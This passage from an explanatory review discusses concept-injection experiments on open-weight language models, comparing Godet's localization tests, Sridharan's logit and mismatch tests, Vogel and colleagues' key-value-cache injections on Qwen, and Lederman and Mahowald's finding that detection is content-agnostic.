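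Godet tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, injecting a quarter of the way through the layers. Accuracy was above chance from around 1 billion parameters upward and generally improved with size. He had been sceptical of introspection in language models and hadn't expected such small ones to succeed. In a separate search over layers, Gemma 3 27B picked the right sentence in 49 of 50 predictions when he injected at layer 18 of 62.

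The revised Llama study used almost the same prompt with ten sentences. Llama identified the sentence with the injection up to 88 percent of the time, where chance is 10 percent. In the strength comparison, the team injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths. A model that always chose the first sentence would score exactly 50 percent, while Llama reached 83 percent. This is much better evidence than the four categories of the first version, because the swap changes only which sentence gets the stronger injection, not the total amount of injection.

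Both abilities depend heavily on the settings. Llama succeeded only when the team injected in the early layers, and its accuracy fell to chance for later injections. In the follow-up, Llama 8B, before any special training, located the right sentence out of ten every time at the best combination of layer and strength, but only 16.8 percent of the time on average over all combinations. If every combination gave either perfect accuracy or chance accuracy (10 percent), that average would mean that about one in thirteen worked.

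Llama averaged 44.1 percent on the strength comparison, below the 50 percent expected by chance. A preference for one position would also give 50 percent, so Llama must have tended to choose the more weakly injected sentence at some settings. The injections still affected its answers there, but the answers were unreliable.

### Why the injection has to come early

According to the revised study, early layers matter because information about the disturbance has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The team disturbed only the tokens of one sentence, so attention must carry some trace of the disturbance from there to the final token, and later layers must turn that trace into a number. A late injection leaves few layers for this, and the residual stream also partly recovers from the disturbance before it can affect the answer.

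Some late injections may also have failed simply because they were too weak for their layer. The team scaled every vector to the same length before multiplying it by the injection strength. The residual stream usually grows longer from layer to layer, so a vector of a given length changes it proportionally less in later layers.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey injected about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. *Introspection via localization* suggests that the difference could come from model size, or from the task, since saying that there is an injection is different from locating it once the answer already says so. The experiments also differ in where the vector is added. Lindsey kept adding it while Claude wrote its answer, so it could affect the answer directly, without attention having to carry it over from an earlier sentence. This makes injecting at a late layer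 much less of a handicap.

Godet also suggests that models locate injections much more reliably than they report them because the bottleneck may be verbalization. A model that can tell where the injection is may be reluctant to say that it can introspect, and post-training could well have this effect. But if reluctance were the whole explanation for Llama, the injection should still have shifted it further toward "yes" on the detection question than on the control question, even if not far enough to change its answer. The shift was no larger on the detection question. A better explanation for Llama is that the information reaches the choice between sentence numbers but not the choice between "yes" and "no".

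### Does finding the sentence require introspection?

Godet argues that a model can't fake high accuracy on his test. He wrote in reply to Shiller's essay that to answer correctly, the model has to detect changes inside itself and reason about them, "which must imply genuine access to its internal states". The text is the same wherever he puts the injection, so the answer must come from the activations.

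But every answer a language model gives about its prompt comes from activations. At the final token, Llama has access to sentence 3 only through attention to the activations that earlier layers computed there. An injected vector reaches the final token by the same route as an unusual word would. The model may therefore be answering an ordinary question about which sentence is the odd one out, without representing the oddness as something in its own processing.

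The model's answer depends on the question, which contradicts the simplest version of this idea, that the injection draws attention to a sentence and the model then gives that sentence's number whatever it is asked. When Godet changed the question to "Which sentence do you prefer?", accuracy fell to chance. A commenter on *Introspection via localization* ran a wider set of questions on Qwen 2.5 14B. The model chose the injected sentence 89 percent of the time when asked for the injected thought, but only 1 percent of the time when asked which sentence was the most concrete, far below the chance rate of 20 percent.

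The same commenter's other results are less favourable to introspection. Qwen chose the injected sentence 80 percent of the time when asked which one stood out and 90 percent when asked which was the most abstract. Many of Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may well carry a meaning like "more general". The injection seems to have changed how the model understood the sentence, much as different wording would have. Godet took the results as confirmation because it makes sense to him that an injected thought would seem abstract or out of place. But a model could judge a sentence abstract without detecting anything about itself.

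Another commenter tried changing one sentence in ways that a reader could see, with no injection at all, and then asked the usual question about the injected thought:

| Change to one of the five sentences | Qwen 2.5 14B chose it | Gemma 3 27B chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected vector | 90% | 90% |
| Typos | 100% | 100% |
| All capitals | 92% | 85% |
| Translation into French | 87% | 87% |
| Text deleted, label kept | 84% | 79% |
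| No change | 20% | 20% |

Choosing the sentence with typos is a sensible guess here, because the prefilled answer already says that there is an injected thought and the model has to pick a sentence. A fairer test is to inject one sentence and put typos in another, which gives the model a correct option. When the commenter did this, the model chose the sentence with typos 94 percent of the time and the injected one 6 percent. Adding a warning to the prompt that one sentence might be a decoy, which looked unusual but contained no injected thought, made almost no difference.

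With a milder decoy, a sentence in French, the model picked the injected sentence 60 percent of the time and the French one 37 percent. This would be expected if injections and strange text both add to a single signal of oddness and the model picks the sentence where that signal is stronger. The strength comparison fits this account too, since a stronger injection makes a sentence odder. The model might also have a separate signal for injections that it fails to use when something more conspicuous is present, but the localization results can be explained without one.

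In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Shiller finds it plausible that models detect odd combinations of concepts in their processing, because this could help them select what to process more closely. But he sees several more steps between such a reaction and a representation of the oddness that the model can reason about. He also asks why that representation would have to be about the model itself, when it could just as well be part of how the model represents the text's writer.

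## Fourteen open-weight models: does injection move every yes-or-no answer?

Injection moved Llama 3.1 8B equally far toward "yes" whether the question was about an injected thought or the shape of the Earth. Agastya Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* (2026) tests whether other models behave the same way, using 14 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo). Its design draws heavily on the revised Llama study, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025). On average, injection moved answers to both kinds of question by about the same amount, but individual models differed a great deal. Sridharan concludes that injection makes a model less sure of any answer it would otherwise give firmly, and that this turns a firm "no" to the question about an injected thought into an occasional "yes".

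### Repeating Lindsey's experiment

Sridharan first tested written replies. He built vectors for 50 nouns and injected each one at seven evenly spaced layers, from 14 percent of the way through the model to the end, and at five strengths from 3.5 to 6. That makes 1,750 injections per model. A reply counted as a success if it claimed detection and then named the right concept.

Some models sometimes succeeded. Sridharan compares the models at their peak rates, which inflates their figures in the same way as Claude's 20 percent. In the discussion under *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, he said that large open models have roughly the same near-zero false positive rate as Opus 4.1.

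Sridharan grants that such replies can meet Lindsey's requirements of accuracy and grounding, but a thermometer meets them too, because its reading is correct and depends on the state of its own sensor. He runs three further tests to see whether the open models do anything more. In each test, the model must answer in one word, and he measures the logit difference between "yes" and "no" at the first token of the reply.

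### Why measure logits?

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a logit difference of d gives "yes" a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The same change in d can have very different effects on p. Suppose injection adds 4 to the logit difference on two questions, one that the model answers with a firm "no" and one on which it hesitates:

| | d before | d after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
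|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm "no" | −10 | −6 | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| Hesitant "no" | −2 | +2 | 12% | 88% |

Counting answers would show a large effect on one question and none on the other. Sridharan, like Godet, objects to Lindsey's control questions for this reason.

The objection is strongest if injection adds a fixed amount to every logit difference. Sridharan argues that injection instead shrinks the differences, in which case firm answers move further and counting them is more informative. If Claude starts at −6 on the detection question, it has to reach about −1.4 to answer "yes" 20 percent of the time, a 77 percent reduction. The same proportional reduction would move a factual question from −10 to −2.3, and Claude would then answer "yes" to it 9 percent of the time, which Lindsey might have noticed. But if the factual question started at −20, the rate would be only 1 percent, and Claude's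 starting points are unpublished.

### An average of zero over very different models

In the logit test, Sridharan gave the model Lindsey's explanation of the experiment and asked, "Did you detect an injected thought? Respond with only YES or NO." For the control, he made the same injection but asked factual questions whose answer is "no", such as "Is the Earth flat?" He subtracted the shift on the factual questions from the shift on the detection question, as Hahami's team had done, and called the result the introspection score.

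The score averaged +0.013 across all the models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. But Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. A score of +4.14 means that injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by a factor about 60 times as large on the detection question as on the factual ones. The average is near zero because the positive and negative scores cancel out, so it isn't evidence that a typical model scores near zero.

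The narrow interval can't reflect how much the models vary. If we treat the 14 models as a sample of open-weight models in general, those four scores make the interval at least as wide as −1 to +1, whatever the other ten scored. Sridharan presumably counted many measurements from each model as separate observations. The resulting interval shows that the average for these models is close to zero, but it is little help in predicting what a fifteenth model would do.

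Averaging over layers and strengths could also hide an effect. If a model detected injections at only one of the seven layers, scoring +3 there and 0 elsewhere, its average would be only +0.43. Sridharan's results page for three Qwen models, *The Logit Experiment*, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the 8B model, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.40 when he injected 14 percent of the way through the layers, but 0.996 at 97 percent. An injection that late leaves the model almost no layers to process it, so a low score there is uninformative.

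The best layer was 28 percent of the way through the 8B model, 55 percent through the 14B model and 14 percent through the 32B model. Sridharan takes this as evidence against a fixed zone where models read their own states. But models might have such a zone at different depths, and Lindsey found different best layers for different tasks within a single model. Reporting only the best layer would again risk picking a lucky setting. Choosing each model's layer on half of the concepts and measuring the score on the other half could avoid both problems.

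### The loss-of-confidence account

To explain why the scores vary so much, Sridharan plotted each question's shift against its logit difference before injection. Questions that started with a very firm "no" moved furthest toward "yes", and those that started closer to zero moved less. Godet had proposed the same explanation after seeing logit differences move toward zero in small models.

The figures for Qwen-32B on *The Logit Experiment* show how this can produce a large score. Without injection, the model starts at −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual ones:

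| Qwen-32B | Before injection | Average shift | Share of the difference lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection question | −2.4 | +0.72 | 30% |
| Factual questions | −8.9 | +3.55 | 40% |

The score of −2.83 is the difference between the two shifts. If the detection question had also lost 40 percent, its shift would have been 0.96 and the score would still have been about −2.6. So nearly all of the score comes from the unequal starting points. It doesn't mean that the model is unusually bad at noticing injections, though comparing the percentages gives no sign that it notices them either.

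Qwen 8B and 14B fit the same pattern. Their starting points on the two kinds of question are much closer together (−15.5 and −17.8 for 8B, −25.1 and −25.5 for 14B), and their scores are much closer to zero (−0.52 for 8B, −0.35 for 14B).

The account could also explain why Qwen-32B's score fell from −2.09 at the weakest injection strength to −3.56 at the strongest. If injection shrinks both logit differences by the same proportion, a stronger injection will widen the gap between the two shifts. A loss of about a third of each difference at the weakest setting and just over half at the strongest would produce these scores with no change in the model's ability to detect anything. Sridharan instead took the fall to mean that stronger injections drown out any signal.

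This is a problem for the logit test itself. Subtracting one shift from the other makes sense if injection adds the same amount to every question, but Sridharan's own results suggest that it doesn't. Suppose a model starts at −4 on the detection question and −12 on the factual ones, and injection moves each a quarter of the way to zero. The shifts are then 1 and 3. If the model also detects the injection, and this adds another 2 to the detection question, both shifts are 3 and the score is zero, so the test misses a real detection.

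The same problem affects high scores. Qwen-1.7B and Llama-3B are among the smallest models in the study, so it would be odd if they were the best at introspection. The loss-of-confidence account would explain their scores if they start out much more confident in their answers to the detection question than to the factual ones. A fairer control would use factual questions that the model answers with about the same confidence as the detection question.

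### Turning the questions around

Questions to which a model firmly answers "yes" can separate a loss of confidence from a push toward "yes", so Sridharan reversed his questions. He asked "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" in place of the detection question and replaced the factual questions with ones like "Is the Earth round?" The possible explanations then predict different shifts:

| If injection causes | "Is the Earth flat?" | "Is the Earth round?" | "Was this a control trial?" |
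|---|---|---|---|
| A push toward "yes" | Toward "yes" | Toward "yes" | Toward "yes" |
| A loss of confidence | Toward "yes" | Toward "no" | Toward "no", if the model starts at "yes" |
| Only a detection of the injection | No change | No change | Toward "no" |

In several models, injection shifted answers to questions about obvious facts from "yes" toward "no", and the shift was strong in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B. It can't be explained by the generic yes-bias that Sridharan described on his results page, which covers only questions with the answer "no".

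Injection made Qwen-235B less likely to answer that the trial was a control, and also less likely to agree with plain facts. Without the factual questions, the first change would have looked like introspection.

Other models fit less well. Gemma-1B moved toward "yes" both on the factual questions and when asked whether the trial was a control. Qwen-14B moved toward "no" on the factual questions but strongly toward "yes" on the control question, so injection made it more inclined to say that nothing had been injected. Mistral-123B moved toward "no" on the control question and toward "yes" on the factual ones, which is what an introspective model should do by Sridharan's criterion. He suspects that the wording of the control question confuses some models. One model out of 14 is weak evidence for introspection, but Mistral-123B would be worth retesting with clearer wording.

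When Sridharan combined the regular and reversed questions and sorted them by their starting logit difference, most of the irregularities disappeared. Large differences in either direction shrank toward zero, which is good evidence that injection weakens firm answers. But many of the points on his plots are factual questions, and they could form a neat line even if the detection question behaved differently. Testing whether a model detects injections requires measuring how far its detection answer departs from that line.

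Shrinkage also can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50 percent if it only brings logit differences closer to zero. It couldn't by itself explain a model that answered "yes" on most injection trials and almost never on controls. That would require something more, such as a vector that pushes the difference past zero. The meaning of the vector can matter too. A commenter on *Introspection or confusion?* found that a "bomb" vector moved the answer toward "no", lowering the logit difference below its starting point, perhaps because it triggered the model's safety training.

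The "entropy" in Sridharan's title is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. He infers that injection increases it, but he measured only the gap between "yes" and "no". That gap could shrink while the model became more certain of a third word, such as the name of the concept. Sridharan acknowledges that he observed a pattern in the outputs, not its cause. One possible cause he gives is that the vector pushes the residual stream outside the range that later layers normally handle, which makes their output less decisive. He suggests measuring the whole distribution and testing whether confidence also falls on multiple-choice questions.

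### Asking about the wrong concept

The mismatch test avoids the problem of unequal starting points by asking the same question under different injections. Sridharan told the model that he might have injected a thought about, say, oceans, and asked whether it detected one. He then injected "oceans", a very different concept such as "masquerades", or nothing. For each of the 50 concepts in the questions, he chose as mismatches the five concepts whose vectors differed most from its own in direction.

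A push toward "yes" or a loss of confidence should affect the matching and mismatched trials about equally. If a model could identify which concept was present, it should move toward "yes" more when the concepts match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of trial. In most of them, the matching injection produced the larger shift for only about half of the concepts, as expected by chance.

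This is the cleanest of the three tests, but it measures whether a model knows the injected concept, not whether it detects the injection. A model that noticed an injection without knowing its content would also respond equally to "oceans" and "masquerades". This possibility is serious because Lederman and Mahowald argue that the large open models in their study detect injections this way. The test also averages over layers and strengths, so it could miss knowledge of the concept that appears only at a few settings.

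Sridharan concludes that the models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, metacognitive representation and internality. The result counts against a representation as specific as "a thought about oceans", but it is less clear how it bears on internality. Sridharan reads the logits at the first token of the reply, before the model has written anything, so any influence the injection has must be internal.

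The result also bears on Shiller's playwright objection. If a steered model said "yes" only so that it could go on to mention the injected concept, it should be less likely to say "yes" when asked about the wrong concept. Asking about the wrong concept made no measurable difference in these models. However, the prompt allowed only a one-word answer, so the models had little opportunity to mention a concept.

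### Where the name comes from

The loss-of-confidence account explains why the model answers "yes", but not why it then names the right concept. Sridharan proposes that the injected vector, which is still active, makes the model likely to produce the concept's name. He calls this concept leakage.

None of the three tests checks this, because they all measure "yes" against "no". Sridharan presents the mismatch test as a way to find out whether the model identifies the concept or the injection merely pushes the concept's name into the output, but the test gives the model no chance to name anything. A direct test would switch the vector off before the model answers.

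That became the main point of disagreement with Theia Vogel, a researcher who had found signs of introspection in a Qwen model. When a reader remarked that Sridharan's results seemed to conflict with Vogel's earlier post, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, he replied "Yes and no". He had tested 14 models to her one, and had used logits because probabilities can hide a shift on the control questions. He agreed that in some models injection moved the detection answer much more than the factual ones, but thought the starting points explained this, and said he would like to hear Vogel's view.

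Vogel answered that the two experiments were different. She had checked his code and found that it kept adding the vector at every position after the injection point, including while the model wrote its reply. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), the paper that grew out of her post, adds the vector only while the model processes an earlier part of the conversation and removes it before the question is asked. Information about the injection can then reach the answer only through the activations stored for those earlier tokens.

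She thinks the continued steering almost certainly causes the uncertainty Sridharan sees in the logits, because a steering vector adds a lot of disturbance along with the concept. It also means his experiment can't be used to distinguish a model that has identified a concept from one that is simply being pushed to say it. Sridharan's reply to the reader came before these objections, and testing more models doesn't answer them, since he steered all 14 in the same way.

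The first objection is plausible but needs testing. The logit tests stop before the model writes anything, but the vector is still active at the end of the prompt, where the model computes its "yes" or "no". Removing the vector earlier should reduce its direct effect on the answer. Repeating Sridharan's factual and reversed questions with this earlier removal would show whether firm answers still weaken.

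Vogel and Sridharan largely agree about the problem with naming. Sridharan proposes that active steering supplies the name, and Vogel says that a design with active steering can't rule this out. Lindsey also kept the injection on while Claude replied, so Sridharan's experiment is closer to the original than Vogel's is. Vogel's criticism limits what Sridharan's results imply about introspection in general, but it also applies to Lindsey's naming results.

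Vogel goes further and calls introspection the only plausible explanation when a model correctly names the injected concept after the vector is turned off. This is too strong, because attention could copy the concept from earlier tokens without the model recognizing it as its own thought. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of copying in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In an earlier exchange with Godet, Vogel cited work that needed steering constants of 0.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 525 for Gemma 3 4B to get similar responses. Sridharan used the same five strengths for every model. Unless his vectors already account for differences in the size of each model's activations, the same strength could be weak for one model and very disruptive for another, which may explain some of the variation in his scores.

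Sridharan doesn't claim that open-weight models can't introspect. To show that they can, he would want to find a circuit that detects that a pattern at a middle layer is anomalous and passes that signal to the output by a route separate from the disturbance. He also had no access to Claude. When he brought up his results in the discussion of *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, the post's author replied that running the mismatch test on Claude would be the decisive experiment and that only someone at Anthropic could do it, and Sridharan agreed.

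## Qwen 32B: a signal that depends on how the question is asked

In Theia Vogel's experiments, the injection ends before the model reads the question. She first described them in December 2025 in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post on vgel.me. She and three colleagues at Charles University then developed the post into a paper, *Latent Introspection*. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. When asked directly, the model almost always denies having received an injection. When the prompt also includes a page of text explaining how a language model could introspect, the probability of "yes" averages 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one. Vogel and her colleagues revised the paper in November 2026, adding prompts and controls and narrowing their claim about what the model is doing.

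### Removing the vector before the question

The design relies on how attention works. At every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares another vector, computed for that token, with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each value to copy. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, so the earlier keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

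Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processes the first user message and a scripted reply consisting of a pair of brackets. This alters the cached keys and values. They then switch the injection off and ask, in a second user message, whether the model detects an injected thought. They start the model's answer with "The answer is" and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

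The model can't infer the answer from its own odd replies, because it hasn't written any. The injection can affect the answer only through the cache, but a model also uses the cache to retain the ordinary text of its prompt.

The prompt says that half of the trials contain an injection, but also that a concept "has been injected into this message", which is false on the trials without one. The comparison is still fair because both kinds of trial use the same text.

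### What the informative text does

With no extra text, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one.

The informative text, placed in the first message, tells the model that it may have heard it can't introspect, but that this is incorrect. It then explains how information travels through the cache and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this text, "yes" rose to 39.9 percent on injection trials but only to 0.8 percent on control trials. That made "yes" about 50 times as likely after an injection, compared with 1.5 times as likely under the short prompt.

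These figures are averages over nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music). In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Vogel (username vgel), Vaněk and colleagues say they picked these nine from a longer list partly because the model detected them well. A typical concept would probably score below 39.9 percent.

### Other ways of asking

The team compared four descriptions of the experiment. One is accurate. Another falsely says that the experimenter has fine-tuned the model to favour a concept. A third, vaguer one leaves out the method and asks, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" The fourth is poetic and asks whether anything is echoing.

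They used each description alone and with each of three background texts: the informative one, a poetic passage about attention, and lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler with as many tokens as the informative text. The revision adds two more texts, for a total of 24 prompts: a cheerful one about growing vegetables on a balcony, which imitates the informative text's encouraging opening, and a sober history of introspection in psychology.

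To score a prompt, the team averages the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so a model that always says "no" scores 50 percent. With the accurate description, Qwen scored 50.1 percent with no background text and about 70 percent with the informative text, clearly higher than with the other texts. Qwen did better with the vague question, scoring between 68 and 84 percent with the four original backgrounds. The highest of these scores came with lorem ipsum.

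So Qwen doesn't need accurate information about introspection to answer correctly. It did about as well with the false description as with the accurate one, answering "yes" when asked about fine-tuning that hadn't happened. It can't identify what kind of intervention took place. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the model may have better access to what is prominent at the moment than to what someone did to its activations. They also suggest that the accurate description may trigger denials learned in training, which the vague question avoids.

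### A hidden ability, or an answer that is easier to tip?

If Qwen has learned to deny unusual abilities, a suitable prompt could weaken the denial and reveal a real ability. A sceptic could answer that the prompt only brings the model closer to an even split between "yes" and "no", where any disturbance will make it answer "yes".

Comparing odds helps separate these two readings. If injection adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, it multiplies the odds of "yes" by a fixed factor, whatever the starting probability. Averaged over the nine concepts, injection multiplied the odds by about 1.5 with the short prompt and by about 80 with the informative text. If the text had only raised the starting probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.8 percent, injection would have raised it further to about 1.2 percent.

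But the informative text also makes the first message much longer, which gives the experimenter more tokens to inject into. The blog post includes a comparison that separates length from information, using a "cat" vector:

| Text in the first message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 0.15% | 0.52% | 3.5 |
| Informative text | 0.76% | 53% | 149 |
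| Informative text, wrong location | 3.3% | 22% | 8.4 |
| Lorem ipsum of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 219 |

The post on vgel.me concludes that length can't fully explain the improvement, since the probability reached 53 percent with the informative text and only 4 percent with the filler. But the injection multiplied the odds by at least as much with the filler. The informative text ended up so far ahead because it started from a probability nearly 40 times as high. This supports the sceptical reading, although it is a single comparison with one concept.

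The result from the wrong-location prompt is harder for the sceptic to explain. This prompt differs from the informative one in a single sentence, which says that the injection affected only the space between the brackets in the scripted reply. "Yes" is more likely before injection with this prompt, but the injection has a much smaller effect. Godet, who had seen injection unsettle all kinds of answers in *Introspection or confusion?*, suggested that noise could explain Vogel's findings. Vogel pointed to this result in response. If noise were responsible, one false sentence about the location shouldn't matter so much. The sentence might weaken the effect by directing the model's attention to the brackets, which also received the injection but make up only a few tokens.

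The poetic passage fits neither reading well. Combined with the accurate description, it raised the probability of "yes" to 47 percent before any injection. The answer should be easiest to tip at that level, but injection lowered the probability.

### Controls for a general disturbance

The paper's control questions include 16 whose answer is plainly "no" and 8 whose answer is plainly "yes". With the accurate description, injection changed the probability of "yes" on these by less than 0.2 percentage points. The change in odds is again more informative. In the blog post, injecting "cat" under the long prompt raised the probability of "yes" on the factual questions from 0.001 to 0.005 percent, which multiplies the odds by roughly 5. This is far less than the factor of 149 for the question about an injected thought.

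The same calculation makes the result with the short prompt look weak. The "cat" vector multiplied the odds of "yes" by 3.5, and a "bread" vector multiplied them by only 1.3. The factual questions were asked with the longer prompt, so the comparison isn't exact, but the slight rise with the short prompt could just be because injection makes the model less sure of its confident answers in general.

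Injection had a larger effect on questions Qwen was unsure about. Its answers to four questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions they shifted more than its answer to the question about an injected thought, but not with the informative text, where that answer shifted by 39.1 points. Some of the weaker detection results may therefore be examples of injection shifting uncertain answers.

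The revision also reports a test in which the team replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same size. Over 16 prompts, noise raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1, so a disturbance of the right size is clearly not enough to produce the effect. The test can't show whether the effect requires the model to recognise a meaningful vector as an injection, or whether such a vector simply affects later processing more than noise does.

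A loss of confidence can't be the full explanation either, since the "cat" vector brought "yes" above 50 percent. Vogel got much higher figures after searching for a better range of layers. At layers 18 to 33, "yes" reached 89 percent with "cat" and 73 percent with "bread", with no change on the control questions. She used only "cat" in the search, so "bread" is a fair test of the new range.

When she steered the model at those layers and asked what it was thinking about, it no longer mentioned cats or bread, although it had when she steered the original range. Detection had improved even so, which makes it difficult to explain detection by a tendency to talk about the concept.

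Wider controls also led the team to drop the blog post's conclusion that Qwen could detect "emergent misalignment", the broad misbehaviour that can appear after researchers fine-tune a model on insecure code. Vogel had injected a vector for it and, in a separate test, had the misaligned model itself process the first part of the conversation, with similar results. In the revision, these two interventions shifted answers to the introspection question by only 2.0 and 0.8 points on average, compared with 16.6 and 11.9 points for questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

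### A signal that fades in the last layers

The logit lens shows a much stronger leaning toward "yes" inside the model than in its answers. The injection ends at layer 42, but the leaning appears only around layer 48. The gap between injection and control trials is widest at about layers 58 to 62, where "yes" approaches 100 percent with the best prompts. It then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar late drop in two much larger models.

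A commenter on LessWrong called this a "buried capability". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider three possible causes. Post-training may have trained the model not to claim such abilities, the model may have picked up from its pre-training text the idea that AI assistants can't introspect, or the last layers may default to "no" when a question is unusual. Comparing base models with their chat versions would help distinguish these causes.

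Some of the peak may not be suppressed knowledge. In the blog post's graphs, part of it also appears, more weakly, without an injection, and the last layers reduce "yes" there too. The same layers also weaken information about which concept was injected, which the model reports as a digit. A learned habit of denying introspection would not obviously affect digits, so the last layers may be changing intermediate guesses more generally. The post also warns that the logit lens can be misleading.

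### How much the model reveals about the concept

Qwen can't name the injected concept unaided. Vogel wrote the start of an answer about what the injected thought seemed to be, stopping at an opening quotation mark where the concept would go. The probability of "cat", the injected concept, never rose much above 0.5 percent at any layer. The injection mostly made words such as "inject", "concept" and "thought" more likely.

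The team therefore gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for the number of the right one. They changed the order of the list between trials. To measure how much the choice reveals, they took the probabilities of the digits at layer 62, discarded "no injection", and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept x and the chosen concept y:

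I = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if the choice were unrelated to the injection. If they are unrelated, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and I is 0. If the injected concept, one of nine equally likely ones, can always be determined from the choice, I reaches its maximum of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

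With the accurate description, the mutual information was 0.61 bits (19 percent of the maximum) without background text and 1.05 bits (33 percent) with the informative background text. Someone who saw the model's choice would still be about as uncertain as if 5.9 equally likely candidates remained in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

Mutual information is not the same as accuracy. A model that always chose "bread" for cats and "cats" for bread would lose no information by it. Sorting the nine concepts perfectly into a group of four and a group of five would already give 0.99 bits. The choices behind the 1.05 bits were very uneven:

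| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On average, the model gave the right concept 30 percent of its probability, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Most of this comes from programming and truth, which together received three quarters of the probability whatever concept was injected. Love and fear are better evidence that the injected content matters. The model chose love eight times as often when it was injected as it did on average, and fear nearly seven times as often.

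The choices also depend on the prompt. In the earlier version of the paper, with the poetic description and passage, Qwen chose death 75 percent of the time when the team had injected that concept. But all 24 prompts in the revision gave at least 0.52 bits of information about the injected concept, and the best gave 1.66.

### Two larger models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran the same 24 prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Both models detected injections well with some prompts, and both showed the late drop seen in Qwen 32B. The effect of the informative text did not replicate.

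With the accurate description, Llama scored 75.2 percent without background text and 37.9 percent with the informative text, mainly because it then said "yes" in 97 percent of trials without an injection. The last two figures imply that it said "yes" in only about 73 percent of trials with an injection. Here the informative text did make Llama more inclined to say "yes" without improving detection, and the injection made it less inclined to say "yes", as a loss of confidence would.

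Qwen 72B scored 88.6 percent with the informative text, but also exceeded 80 percent with most of the other texts. Its best score, 96.6 percent, came from combining the false story about fine-tuning with the poetic passage. Qwen 72B clearly carries a usable signal, but the prompt doesn't need to explain introspection to bring it out.

The highest mutual information was 0.92 bits in Llama and 1.19 in Qwen 72B. In the earlier version of the paper, the prompts that made Qwen 32B more likely to report an injection also tended to reveal more about the concept (correlation 0.68). The team took this as a sign of a single underlying ability. Neither larger model shows a significant correlation, and the revision leaves open whether detecting an injection and identifying the concept share a mechanism.

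### Whether the model recognises the trace

Lederman and Mahowald object that the design doesn't clearly separate two effects of steering, which can make a concept more probable and may also lead the model to recognise that someone has injected it. They find it striking that the cache preserves information about the concept after the steering stops. But that information could keep influencing the model's choices without the model recognising it as something in its own processing.

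Shuffling the list partly addresses this. A higher probability for the word "love" doesn't by itself favour the digit next to it, so the model has to connect what is left of the injection with an item on the list. That connection needn't involve recognition, though. If the cache makes everything related to love more prominent, attention may favour that item and copy its number, just as it might if the first message had been a love letter. One could test this by showing the model the same list and asking it to pick any item. If it chose "love" as often as when asked about an injection, its original answer would show only that the concept was still active.

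Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept much of this in their revised paper. They now describe the behaviour as "concept-specific intervention reporting", in which the injected representation persists and later processing uses it to answer. They say that none of their results requires a second-order representation, and that they haven't tested whether the signal distinguishes an injection from a change to the prompt. They also accept that anomaly detection, together with a concept that persists in the cache, could produce both the "yes" and the choice from the list. Two such separate signals would explain why, in the blog post, Qwen answered "yes" more than half the time when the "cat" vector was injected but almost never chose cats from the list.

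## Qwen 235B and Llama 405B: noticing an injection without knowing what it was

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found a similar gap between detection and identification in two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often claimed to detect an injected thought, and neither did so in control trials. But they usually failed to name the right concept, and their most common wrong answer was "apple". Lederman and Mahowald call this detection content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. They argue that when a model does name the right concept, it is because the injected vector steers it toward the word.

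The paper has two quite different versions. The first, *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, also argued that the models have direct access to their internal states. The April 2026 revision, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, withdrew that argument because further tests had undermined the main evidence for it.

### How often the models notice

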